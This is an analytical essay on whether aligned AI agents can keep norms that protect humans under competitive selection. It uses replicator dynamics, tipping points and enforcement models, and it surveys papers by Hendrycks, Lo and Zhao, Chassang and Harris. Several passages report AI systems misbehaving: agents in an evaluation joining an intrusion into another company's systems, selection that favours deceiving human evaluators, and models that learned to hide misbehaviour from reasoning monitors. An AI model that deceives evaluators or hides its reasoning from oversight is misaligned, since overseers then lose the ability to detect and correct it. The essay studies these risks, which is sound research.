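# Whether an early majority of aligned AI agents could lock in norms that protect humans

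## The question and the basic model of competing agent types

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a large language model, that takes actions over many steps on behalf of a person or an organisation. It may write code, place orders or negotiate with other agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of running copies. When many agents work side by side and people keep and copy the ones that do well, the make-up of the population shifts, even if nobody alters any individual agent. So someone who has built even a million well-behaved agents still doesn't know what the population will look like later.

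Most of the tools for thinking about this question come from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain animal behaviour and economists later applied to firms and conventions. In its models, each individual has a way of behaving, and more successful behaviours become more common. Researchers can then calculate where the population ends up without assuming that anyone works out the best move.

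In the basic model, 100 agents each produce one unit of something valuable. Ninety-five are aligned, meaning they give up some of their own resources or growth to benefit or protect humans. They send half of their output to humans and spend the other half on expansion. The other five are selfish, meaning they put all their resources into their own growth. "Selfish" describes only how they use their output, not their motives. New agents are copies of existing ones, and agents that invest more in expansion get more copies. The question is whether the majority's norm of sharing lasts or wears away, and whether the answer would change if the majority had started at 60 or 99.

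Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. The best-known modern case for pessimism is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, argues that this danger depends on AIs coming to reproduce without human supervision. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies the narrower question of whether agents could police one another. It assumes that humans have no control after the start, so any protection for them has to come from how the agents treat each other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) keeps humans in the model and studies whether they can make alignment advantageous by helping the agents that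 deserve it.

### What stands in for reproduction and mutation

Agents have no genes, but natural selection doesn't require them. Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated: individuals vary, later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Resemblance is the easiest condition for software to meet. A company can copy an agent or adapt last year's version, and one agent can design or imitate another. Even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what an agent can pass on without any change to the underlying model: prompts, memories, tools, code, and adapters, which are small add-ons to a model's weights.

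An agent type may not need to make full copies of itself to spread. According to Lo and Zhao, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang notes that the official reports don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself. Instead, ideas spread between agents. One agent posted its findings on an improvised message board, along with a mistaken reading of how the evaluators scored the task. A later agent with the same task accepted that reading and went on to organise hundreds of others. A model can treat winning a follower this way much like making a copy, so fitness is the rate at which a type gains copies or followers.

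Mutation means any change of an agent's type, whether through a copying error, retraining, rewritten instructions or experience. Biological mutation is blind. An agent's need not be, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a companion to their coevolution paper, compare three ways in which a population can adapt:

- Under Darwinian evolution each individual's behaviour stays fixed, and a good behaviour spreads only because its carriers multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if the carriers start out rare.
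- Under Lamarckian evolution individuals also learn, and pass on what they learned.
- Under agent-directed evolution individuals produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best.

When learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three in the model and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. If the agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, however, more searching only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. A norm of sharing with humans therefore seems to be something that could be at risk in two ways. Agents that judge their own revisions by how fast they grow will tend to revise the norm away, and the first selfish agent can appear without a chance error.

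Researchers disagree about how far this describes present systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, distinguish "breeding", in which humans control the process, from uncontrolled evolution in an open "ecosystem", and argue that today's systems are already capable enough for a shift from the first to the second. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, regards variation and selection in AI development as domestication, since humans set the benchmarks and decide what reproduces. The disagreement matters for the 95 agents because if people do the copying, and they copy the agents that treat humans well, then aligned agents have the higher fitness and the problem mostly goes away. The model below assumes the hard case, in which how often an agent is copied depends only on its growth.

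### The replicator equation

A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, turns differences in fitness into changes in share. In the form that Chassang uses, it reads:

dx/dt = x · (f − F) / F

Here x is the share of one type, f is that type's fitness, and F is the average fitness of the population, with each type weighted by its share. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The change is larger when the type's fitness is further from the average, but a very rare type grows slowly in absolute terms because there are few of it to copy. Many textbooks leave out the division by F, which affects the speed of change but not its direction.

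In one step with the 100 agents, using illustrative numbers, each aligned agent invests half a unit in expansion, so its fitness is 0.5. Each selfish agent invests the whole unit, so its fitness is 1. Average fitness is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525. The aligned share therefore changes by 0.95 × (0.5 − 0.525) / 0.525 ≈ −0.045, and the selfish share rises by about 0.045.

In Chassang's version, a unit of time is long enough for as many new agents to appear as the population contains. If that happens in a single step, the 95 aligned agents become about 90.5 and the five selfish agents become about 9.5. If only 40 of the 100 agents turn over in a round, the aligned group falls to about 93. Aligned agents still make up more than 90 percent of the population in both cases, but the selfish group has grown by about nine tenths in the first and about a third in the second.

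The equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. It contains no mutation, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. In its simplest uses, every agent is equally likely to meet any other. These simplifications make the equation easy to work with, but they also mean that it can't answer every question about how long a majority lasts.

### When fitness depends on the mix

In the example above, a selfish agent has twice the fitness of an aligned one whatever the mix. Often, though, fitness is frequency-dependent, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are. The classic example is the sex ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, whichever sex is rarer has the higher fitness. The biologist R. A. Fisher saw that this pushes a population towards equal numbers of each, so neither sex can crowd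 out the other.

An early majority would need the reverse situation, where being common is an advantage, as in coordination games. Suppose that trading agents use one of two contract formats, A or B, and that two agents can close a deal only if they use the same one. A deal is worth 2 to each side in format A and 3 in format B.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| An agent using A earns | 2 | 0 |
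| An agent using B earns | 0 | 3 |

Let p be the share of agents using A, and suppose agents meet at random. An A agent meets another A agent with probability p, so its fitness is 2p. A B agent's fitness is 3(1 − p). The two are equal when 2p = 3 − 3p, which gives p = 0.6. With 70% of agents on format A, the fitnesses are 1.4 and 0.9, and one full step of the replicator equation takes A from 70% to about 78%. With 55% on A, the fitnesses are 1.1 and 1.35, and the same step takes A down to just under 50%. Format A therefore spreads only if its share starts above 60%, so a simple majority is not enough.

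The tipping point is a 60% share of A. It separates two basins of attraction, each the set of starting shares from which a population moves to a given end state. A population that starts above 60% moves to all A, and one that starts below it moves to all B. A tipping point can be somewhere other than one half because its position depends on the payoffs, so a format that is worth more to its users can win even when it starts as a minority. The first example, with sharing and selfish agents, has no tipping point because the selfish agents do better at every share.

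### Evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the standard test of whether a type can persist against competitors. They introduced it in their 1973 *Nature* article, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", to explain why some animals fight with restraint. Maynard Smith, who credited Price with the idea, developed it fully in his book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982).

Call the established type S and the newcomer T. An invader is a new type that appears at a very small share, so nearly everyone that anybody meets is an S. Type S is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible T, one of two things holds:

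- S earns more against S than T does.
- S and T earn the same against S, and S earns more against T than T does.

The tie-breaker in the second condition applies when a newcomer, T, does exactly as well as the established type, S, in encounters with S. Selection then depends on the rare meetings in which the partner is a newcomer. If S and T earn the same in those meetings too, selection favours neither, and the newcomer's share can rise or fall by chance. If T earns more than S in them, selection favours T and it spreads.

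Both formats in the table pass the test. In a population of A agents, an A earns 2 and a B earns nothing, and in a population of B agents, a B earns 3 and an A earns nothing. The same population can therefore be stable in either of two opposite states, and where it starts determines which one it reaches. An early majority could matter only if the population has this property. In the example of the 95, selfishness passes the test but sharing fails it, because among aligned agents a selfish agent earns 1 for expansion and an aligned agent earns 0.5.

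Chassang restates the test for whole populations. A population is stable if there is some threshold such that, when any one new type enters at a share below it, the population returns to exactly its original state under the replicator equation. The threshold can be any size above zero, whether 40% or 0.01%.

### Three strengths of lock-in

Lock-in means a state that persists for a very long time because the process itself restores it. The term covers several quite different degrees of security, and mistaking one for another can cause considerable confusion.

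In the weakest form of lock-in, the population can drive out a rare invader. Evolutionary stability requires only this. It is easy to check, since one only has to compare what the two types earn when nearly everyone is of the established type.

A population might also recover from a large shock, such as a faulty update that turns a quarter of the agents selfish or a competitor's release of thousands of selfish agents at once. Whether it does depends on the size of the basin of attraction, and evolutionary stability is little guide to that size. If a deal in format B is worth 18 instead of 3, format A is still evolutionarily stable, and five B agents among 100 die out. But A now needs more than 90% of the population to survive. If 11 agents switch, the B agents have a fitness of 1.98 against 1.78 for the rest, and the whole population goes over to B.

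The most demanding sense is that the population lasts under endless mutation. Some agents are always changing, and because the population is finite, chance will eventually produce enough simultaneous changes to carry it past the tipping point. It may later return the same way. The question is then which state the population occupies for most of a very long history. The replicator equation can't answer this, but it can be studied using stochastic stability, which H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and colleagues introduced in 1993. A state is stochastically stable if a population still spends a positive fraction of the time there, in the very long run, as mutation becomes very rare.

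In the original table, "all A" has a large basin but fails this last test. The population returns to A after 39 of 100 agents switch to B, which most people would call robust. But it takes 41 switches to leave "all A" and 61 to leave "all B". Because the population leaves A more easily than B, it spends nearly all its time at B over a long enough period.

How much that should worry anyone depends on how long "long enough" is. Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of changing format in a given round. The chance that 41 or more of the 100 change in the same round is then around one in 10^54, so "all A" is locked in for all practical purposes. With a 25% chance per agent, it is about one in 3,000. Both figures are illustrative and ignore changes left over from earlier rounds. Agents that rewrite their own instructions every day may well change fast enough for the long-run outcome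 to arrive quickly. Independence is also a generous assumption. Lo and Zhao base their coevolution model on the fact that agents of one lineage share weights and infrastructure and so can fail together. Such a fault could switch 41 agents as easily as one.

These tests don't measure whether a state is good, so a population that has tipped to selfishness can be locked in just as firmly. A norm can also last without being enough to protect humans. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can preserve a population of AIs that still does some things that benefit humans, but too few to prevent human numbers from declining as AIs become abundant.

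## Why a majority alone may only delay decline

In the example of the 95 sharing agents, an aligned agent grew half as fast as a selfish one, but the difference could be much smaller. Let c be the fraction of its growth that an aligned agent gives up to benefit humans, so that it gains 1 − c copies for every copy a selfish agent gains. Suppose nobody rewards or punishes any agent, so c stays the same whether aligned agents make up 99% of the population or 1%. The ratio of aligned to selfish agents is then multiplied by 1 − c in every generation.

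A population that starts at 99% has 99 aligned agents for each selfish one. It reaches 50% when that ratio falls to 1, which takes ln 99 / −ln(1 − c) generations. That is about 90 generations if alignment costs 5% of growth, and about 4,600 if it costs 0.1%. The same illustrative calculation for other starting shares gives these numbers of generations until half the population is selfish:

| Aligned share at the start | c = 0.5 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.001 |
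|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 8 | 405 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 43 | 2,196 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 90 | 4,593 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 135 | 6,903 |

At a cost of 5%, raising the starting share from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%, adds only about 45 generations to the delay. Cutting the cost from 5% to 0.1% makes the delay about 50 times longer. Some people argue that protecting humans would cost a capable AI population almost nothing, in which case the delay could be very long. But the starting share affects only the length of the delay. The decline is also easy to miss early on, because at a cost of 5% the aligned share drops from 99% to about 91% in the first 45 generations and then to 50% in the next 45.

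How long this takes in years depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate takes three months to a year, so 90 generations would last between 22 and 90 years. Agents that could copy and replace one another every day would go through 90 generations in three months.

Starting with no selfish agents doesn't help much if mutation can produce them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one in every 1,000 copies of an aligned agent turns out selfish, and that aligned agents leave 5% fewer copies than selfish ones. A population that starts 100% aligned then falls to half aligned after about 77 generations, sooner than one that starts 99% aligned and never mutates.

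### How human help can make alignment pay

The decline above doesn't account for anything humans might do in return for good treatment, but Lo and Zhao's model does. Its basic unit is a lineage, a family of AI instances such as all the copies of one model. In each generation, every instance either takes the aligned action, which is to provide a service to humans using a fraction c of its resources, or puts all its resources into replication. A lineage passes on f, the probability that an instance takes the aligned action. In a large lineage with f = 0.3, about 30% of the instances help humans in each generation.

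With probability p in each generation, a shock hits all the instances at once. It could be a fault in shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown. How many instances survive and reproduce depends on how much repair they get. The lineage can repair itself with capacity h_A, and humans can repair it with capacity h_H. Humans help an aligned instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. At s = 1 they help only aligned instances, and at s = 0.5 they help both kinds equally.

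Suppose a shock hits in 5% of generations (p = 0.05), full alignment slows growth by 10% in the others (c = 0.10), targeting is perfect and lineages have no capacity for self-repair. A wholly selfish lineage grows fastest in normal times but vanishes at the first shock because nobody restores it. A wholly aligned lineage recovers best from every shock but grows more slowly the rest of the time. Growth multiplies over time, so the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run, and here that is the half-and-half lineage (f = 0.5). Lo and Zhao ran one simulation of six lineages over 200 generations with these numbers. The less aligned lineages gained share in quiet periods and the more aligned ones gained share after a run of shocks, but the half-and-half lineage became the most common.

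So selection can favour alignment even though alignment slows growth in normal times, because it works as insurance. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the aligned fraction that selection favours. When humans help only after shocks, the formula is:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. Lo and Zhao name the three terms as follows:

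- **Hedge**, p/c, is the value of the insurance. It grows as shocks become more common and as alignment becomes cheaper.
- **Leakage** is the loss from imperfect targeting. If selfish instances sometimes get restored anyway, there is less reason to pay for alignment.
- **Substitution** is the loss from self-repair. A lineage that can restore its own instances needs less help from humans.

In the example, the hedge term is 0.5. If targeting is 95% accurate, leakage subtracts about 0.05, and selection favours an aligned fraction of about 0.45. At 80% accuracy, leakage subtracts 0.32, leaving a fraction of 0.18. If targeting is 95% accurate but the lineage has a fifth of the humans' capacity for repair, the fraction is about 0.24. These three figures are illustrative calculations from the formula.

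Leakage and substitution can only reduce the aligned fraction that post-shock help sustains, so that fraction can never exceed p/c. If shocks come once in 50 generations (p = 0.02) and alignment puts agents at a 10% disadvantage (c = 0.1), the ceiling is 20%. Making AI systems more reliable lowers p, and so lowers this ceiling.

There are also thresholds beyond which selection favours no alignment at all. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, humans must target with more than about 85.5% accuracy, even if the lineage can't repair itself. And once the lineage's own capacity for repair reaches about 20% of the humans' capacity, perfect targeting isn't enough. Lo and Zhao describe two ways in which a lineage could cross that line:

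- It could invest in self-repair. Suppose that targeting is 95% accurate, alignment costs 10% and h_H = 1. Each unit of resources spent on alignment then earns 9 units of restoration from humans. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than 9, selection drops alignment abruptly and completely.
- It could simply become numerous. If humans have a fixed total capacity for repair, each instance gets less of it as the AI population grows. If the population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears for good, even though nobody has improved the technology for self-repair.

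The insurance also depends on instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some are aligned while others are selfish. Copies of one model may well act alike. If they all take the same action in each generation, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours either full alignment or none. With p = 0.05, c = 0.10 and perfect targeting, their formulas imply that independent instances keep some alignment until the lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches 53% of the humans', whereas alignment collapses at about 16% if instances act together.

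Rewarding alignment all the time supports it much more strongly. Let B be the reward that a helped instance receives in a normal generation, as a fraction of its ordinary output. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, selection favours full alignment even without shocks. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 5%, a reward of 6.25% would be enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping a relative spreads if the benefit times the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. Accurate targeting plays the role of relatedness. If humans help all AIs equally, selection favours zero alignment, however generous the help is. A healthier and richer human population may be better able to support AI, but selfish lineages benefit from that as much as aligned ones do.

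To see how often these conditions would hold, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters, with shocks in 0.1% to 5% of generations and alignment costing 2% to 50%. Humans helped only after shocks, and lineages had no capacity for self-repair. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the draws, and enough to keep the human population from shrinking in only 2.4%. A normal-time reward of 20% raised that 2.4% to 36.4%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the ranges are guesses and, as Lo and Zhao point out, nobody has a record of shocks from which to estimate p.

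### What happens when human control ends

An early aligned majority would probably come from human control. Developers would train agents to respect human interests, and people would refuse to deploy the ones that didn't, although penalties are limited when inspection is imperfect. Lo and Zhao ask what happens if that control later ends, so that agents spread according to their growth rates and the way humans help them stays fixed.

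By their Proposition 8, the population's average aligned fraction converges to f*, the fraction that selection now favours, as long as some lineage has that fraction. The mix left by human control does not affect the end state. If f* is zero, the least aligned lineage present takes over. A population with no wholly selfish lineage would therefore keep some alignment, but only until mutation produced a more selfish lineage.

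The decline can be fast if humans help all AIs equally. Lo and Zhao's example has a cost of 5%, rare shocks and 50 AI generations per human generation. Within one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish instances falls to about 7.7% of its starting value (0.95^50). If fully aligned instances started as a 99% majority, for illustration, their share would fall to about 88% after one human generation and 37% after two. With 120 AI generations per human generation, the top of the range Lo and Zhao consider, it would fall to about 17% after one.

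The process is much slower when human help still favours some alignment. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, each starting with 40 generations of penalties and rewards that produced a mostly aligned population. One human generation (50 AI generations) after these controls ended, the average aligned fraction was still at least 0.87 in all three cases. The long-run values were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38, and getting within 0.05 of them typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. The case that ended at 0.20 had looked safe for a long time, but it fell short of the one third that humans needed in that simulation to avoid decline. Someone who checked the population soon after control ended could easily mistake a slow decline for lock-in.

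The order of events therefore matters. If humans have accurate targeting in place before control ends, selection favours some alignment from the first day. If they develop it later, aligned lineages must recover from whatever share they have left. The recovery time grows with the logarithm of how far behind they are and shrinks as their growth advantage increases. An early majority gives humans time to set up targeting, and a larger majority gives them somewhat more.

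### Whether humans would keep targeting their help

Targeting takes effort, since someone has to work out which agents behave well and then direct resources to them. Better-behaved AI also benefits people who made no such effort. Lo and Zhao model this with two types of human. Targeting humans make the effort to check before they help, while indiscriminate humans skip the check and help aligned and selfish instances equally.

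Let κ be the share of the benefit from aligned AI that reaches only the humans who target. At κ = 0 everyone benefits equally, so targeting humans do worse than other humans by exactly the cost of targeting, and Proposition 3 shows that they die out. Alignment then disappears too, because nobody rewards it. If κ is large enough, targeting can survive, but only above a critical mass. A few targeting humans can't make alignment worthwhile for the agents, so they bear the cost and get nothing back. Above the critical mass, agents become more aligned, which raises the private return to targeting and pushes the share of targeting humans towards 100%.

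With p = 0.05, c = 0.10, no self-repair and targeting humans who are 95% accurate, Lo and Zhao's formula implies that more than 54% of humans must target before selection favours any alignment at all. The critical mass at which targeting becomes worthwhile is higher still. This critical mass falls as AI becomes more important to people's lives, because good behaviour then brings larger benefits. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, targeting could spread to everyone or die out from the same starting share of humans, depending on how quickly AI became abundant.

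In this model, the tipping point is among the humans, where a majority that rewards alignment can sustain itself. Being in the majority doesn't help aligned agents persist, because selection acts on each lineage in the same way whatever the mix of agents.

The model of human behaviour is crude. People in it inherit the habit of targeting, which spreads through population growth, a process that would take generations. But a government could require audits of the agents it buys, or an insurer could charge more for badly behaved ones, and neither would depend on population growth. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change the result. The free-rider problem would remain, though, since a company that skips the audit saves money and still benefits from the good behaviour that other companies' audits produce.

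### Whether selection among AIs works this way

The calculations so far assume that the fastest-growing agents are the ones that spread, unless humans deliberately intervene. Hendrycks defends a version of this assumption by arguing that companies and armies that adopt the most effective agents beat those that don't, and that agents with weak constraints tend to be more effective because they have more options. For example, an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and more. Competition also pushes people to hand decisions to AIs and check them less, because checking is slow. Hendrycks sees a sign of this in the shift from older AI programs, whose rules people could read, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. He also doubts that the mechanisms that support altruism among animals, such as kinship and returned favours,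 would protect humans from AIs that surpass them at everything.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which has made many breeds meek and obedient. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion requires blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses which traits to keep. AI development also differs from textbook evolution because companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and because engineers often make large planned changes, while changes in biological evolution are mostly small and random.

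Boudry and Friederich quote a similar argument that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos made in 2015. He wrote that a system that didn't do what people wanted would soon die out, while those with "even a slight edge in serving us better" would multiply. Domingos also imagined the opposite case, a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes them and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that this kind of selection would produce dangerous machines.

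Market competition could produce results that no individual buyer or company wants. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry by pointing to the history of other risky technologies. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

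They concede that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in a great many, and engineers understand its workings far less well. But they don't think this makes selection blind. Breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. Their ignorance made breeding riskier, and some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but it didn't make breeding favour selfishness.

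I think the comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, though, because an air passenger is both the customer and the person at risk, while many harms from AI agents would fall on people other than the customer. A company may be very happy with an agent that misleads its competitors' customers or passes its costs on to the public, and it will run more copies of it. Selection for usefulness therefore protects whoever does the selecting, not necessarily humans in general. Boudry and Friederich partly grant this when they note that an army could breed lethal AI systems under full human control, so "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the disagreement is about whether the people who choose which agents to copy reward alignment accurately and generously enough to offset its disadvantages. Buyers plausibly do so for behaviour that they can see and that affects them.

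Behaviour that humans can't see is a problem for the domestication argument, because an agent that understood how humans were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, since an agent must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. For deception to count as a product of natural selection, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

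*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers a possible reason. In its model, each AI program designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Humans therefore control fitness completely, as the domestication argument requires. Harris nevertheless shows that if deceiving human evaluators increases a program's fitness beyond what its real capability contributes, evolution selects for both capability and deception. No program needs a prior motive to deceive. If two programs do equally good work but one happens to give evaluators too favourable an impression, that one gets more computing power, and so do its descendants if they share the trait.

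An experiment that Lo and Zhao cite suggests that this can also happen during training. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. Under strong optimisation pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour and continued it. The researchers were training individual models and looking for the problem, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about competing populations, but it shows that human-directed selection can reward hiding misbehaviour.

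Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that there is no human judge to fool. This could work for some capabilities, but it is harder to see how it would work for alignment, because respect for human interests is difficult to measure that way. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and their ability to adjust their designs to what humans or other AIs do, both of which seem likely to matter for deception.

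Harris's results also complicate the simple arithmetic of decline. In his model, a program's long-run success depends on the average growth of its whole line of descendants, so the program with the most copies now may lose if its successors are worse than it is. An aligned type that grows 5% more slowly could therefore outlast a selfish type if, say, 10% of the selfish type's copies came out broken. But Harris's main theorem suggests that this advantage may not last. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a permanent exact copy of itself, the population's average fitness converges to the highest level any program can reach. Reliable copying would preserve a faster-growing selfish type just as well as it would preserve the aligned agents' norm.

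## How refusing to deal with violators creates a tipping point

In the simple copying model, a selfish agent grows as fast among 95 aligned agents as among 95 selfish ones, so being outnumbered doesn't hurt it. In Chassang's model, by contrast, no agent can produce anything valuable alone, and an aligned agent can refuse to work with one that doesn't share with humans.

### The farming game

The model is an economy of farms, each run by an AI agent. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and neither crop is worth anything until two farms combine their harvests to make beer. Every round has three stages:

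1. Each farm grows its crop. In the mathematical version, every harvest is one unit.
2. Chance pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent reads its partner's constitution, the written principles that an agent consults when it acts, and accepts or refuses the trade. If both accept, each farm gets one unit of beer. If either refuses, both get nothing.
3. Each agent sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

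Some farms then die. A surviving farm's chance of winning a vacant plot is proportional to the beer it invested, and the new farm takes on the winner's constitution. Fitness in this game is therefore the amount of beer a farm invests in expansion.

An agent accepts a trade if the value of the beer, plus a term that depends on the partner's type, is at least zero. For an agent without trading rules, that term is always zero, so it accepts everyone. For an enforcer, the term is negative enough to outweigh the value of the beer when the partner is a violator, so the enforcer turns down a trade that would have helped it grow. An agent that puts a weight of α on giving also sends α/(1 + α) of its beer to humans, which is half when α is 1 and nothing when α is 0.

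None of these agents calculates whether good behaviour will benefit it later. Chassang contrasts this with older economic models of community enforcement, in which players behave honestly because they would otherwise lose future business. When enforcers shun a selfish farm in the beer economy, it stays selfish but wins fewer vacant plots, so its constitution becomes rarer.

Let x be the share of enforcers and s the fraction of beer they send to humans, and suppose that all the other agents are selfish. An enforcer meets another enforcer with probability x. They trade, and each invests 1 − s. Otherwise the enforcer meets a selfish agent, refuses it and gets nothing, so its fitness is (1 − s)x. A selfish agent accepts everyone, but only other selfish agents accept it. It therefore trades with probability 1 − x and invests the whole unit, which gives it a fitness of 1 − x. The two are equal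 when

x* = 1/(2 − s)

This share is the tipping point, and it is larger for more generous norms. It is 52.6% if enforcers send a tenth of their beer to humans, 66.7% if they send half and 90.9% if they send nine tenths.

The game has the same structure as a choice between two contract formats. Enforcers and selfish agents form two closed markets, and an agent does better in the larger one. If the markets are the same size, the selfish one grows faster because nothing leaves it, so the tipping point cannot be below one half.

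With 95 enforcers that share half and five selfish agents, the fitnesses are 0.475 and 0.05. In one full generation of the replicator equation, the selfish share falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Without refusals it rose to about 9.5%. Smaller majorities are much less secure. These illustrative paths, also for s = 0.5, start on either side of the tipping point:

| Generation | Enforcers, starting at 70% | Enforcers, starting at 60% |
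|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 87% | 17% |
| 4 | 96% | 2% |

The population that starts at 60% enforcers still has an enforcer majority after one generation, but three generations later it has almost none. Refusal also lowers enforcers' fitness once they are rare. Five enforcers among 95 selfish agents refuse nearly every partner they meet, so their fitness is 0.025, compared with 0.5 for an aligned agent that shared half but traded with everyone. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers are meant to avoid this by sharing and excluding only while their type is common enough.

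### How detection, sanctions and costs move the tipping point

Refusal in the farming game is unusually harsh. Enforcers recognise every violator, a refused violator loses the whole trade, and the enforcer loses its own harvest too. A more general calculation, which is an illustration and doesn't come from Chassang, separates these effects. It uses four quantities, all measured as fractions of normal growth:

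- c is the cost of alignment, as before.
- q is the probability that an enforcer recognises a violator it meets.
- L is what a violator loses when an enforcer recognises it.
- k is what an enforcer loses for every violator it meets, because of forgone deals or the work of investigating.

An enforcer's fitness is then 1 − c − k(1 − x), and a violator's is 1 − qLx. They are equal at

x* = (c + k)/(qL + k)

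The tipping point is below 100% only if qL is greater than c. When almost everyone is an enforcer, enforcers meet hardly any violators, so k stops mattering. A rare violator saves c by not sharing and expects to lose qL. If c is larger than qL, violators spread however large the majority of enforcers is, so enforcers have no basin of attraction.

Suppose that alignment costs 5% of growth (c = 0.05), meeting a violator costs an enforcer 2% (k = 0.02), and a recognised violator loses 40% (L = 0.4). The tipping point then depends on detection as follows:

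| Chance of recognising a violator (q) | Expected loss (qL) | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | None |

With a 50% chance of detection, enforcers can take over from a minority of about a third. At 20%, they need a large majority. Below 12.5%, no starting share is large enough, and the enforcers' share falls even if it starts at 99%. Weak enforcement still slows the decline. With a 10% chance of detection, a population that starts with 99% enforcers takes roughly 275 generations to become half selfish, compared with 90 if nobody enforces anything.

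The tipping point depends on the detection rate q multiplied by the sanction L, so doubling either one has the same effect. But a violator can't lose more than it has, which limits L. With c = 0.05, a detection rate below 5% can't sustain the norm even if every violator that enforcers recognise loses all its growth.

What enforcers lose by refusing violators affects where the tipping point lies, but not whether there is one. With q = 0.2, the tipping point is 62.5% if refusing violators doesn't reduce an enforcer's growth, and 83.3% if each encounter with a violator reduces it by 10%. The threshold in the farming game is so high because an enforcer that refuses a partner loses everything it would have invested. That game is the case in which q and L are both 1, c equals s, and k equals 1 − s. If enforcers shared a tenth and lost nothing by refusing, their tipping point would be 10% instead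 of 52.6%. Enforcers that can quickly find another partner could therefore manage with a much smaller share of the population, provided that the violators they refuse can't do the same.

The model so far assumes that enforcers never mistake an aligned agent for a violator. If they wrongly refuse aligned partners with probability e, the term qL becomes (q − e)L. With q = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the tipping point in the example rises from 31.8% to 38.9%. With q = 0.2 and e = 0.1, there is no longer a tipping point, because behaving well reduces an agent's risk of being refused too little to make up for what the agent gives up.

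Agents must also be willing to bear k. Bowles and Gintis suggest in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* that many humans are predisposed to punish people who violate their group's norms, even when this leaves the punishers worse off than other members. A developer can write a similar rule into an agent's constitution, but following it will still leave the agent worse off. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that cooperators who don't punish can exploit those who do. The formula omits this problem because it assumes that every aligned agent enforces.

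### What enforcement depends on

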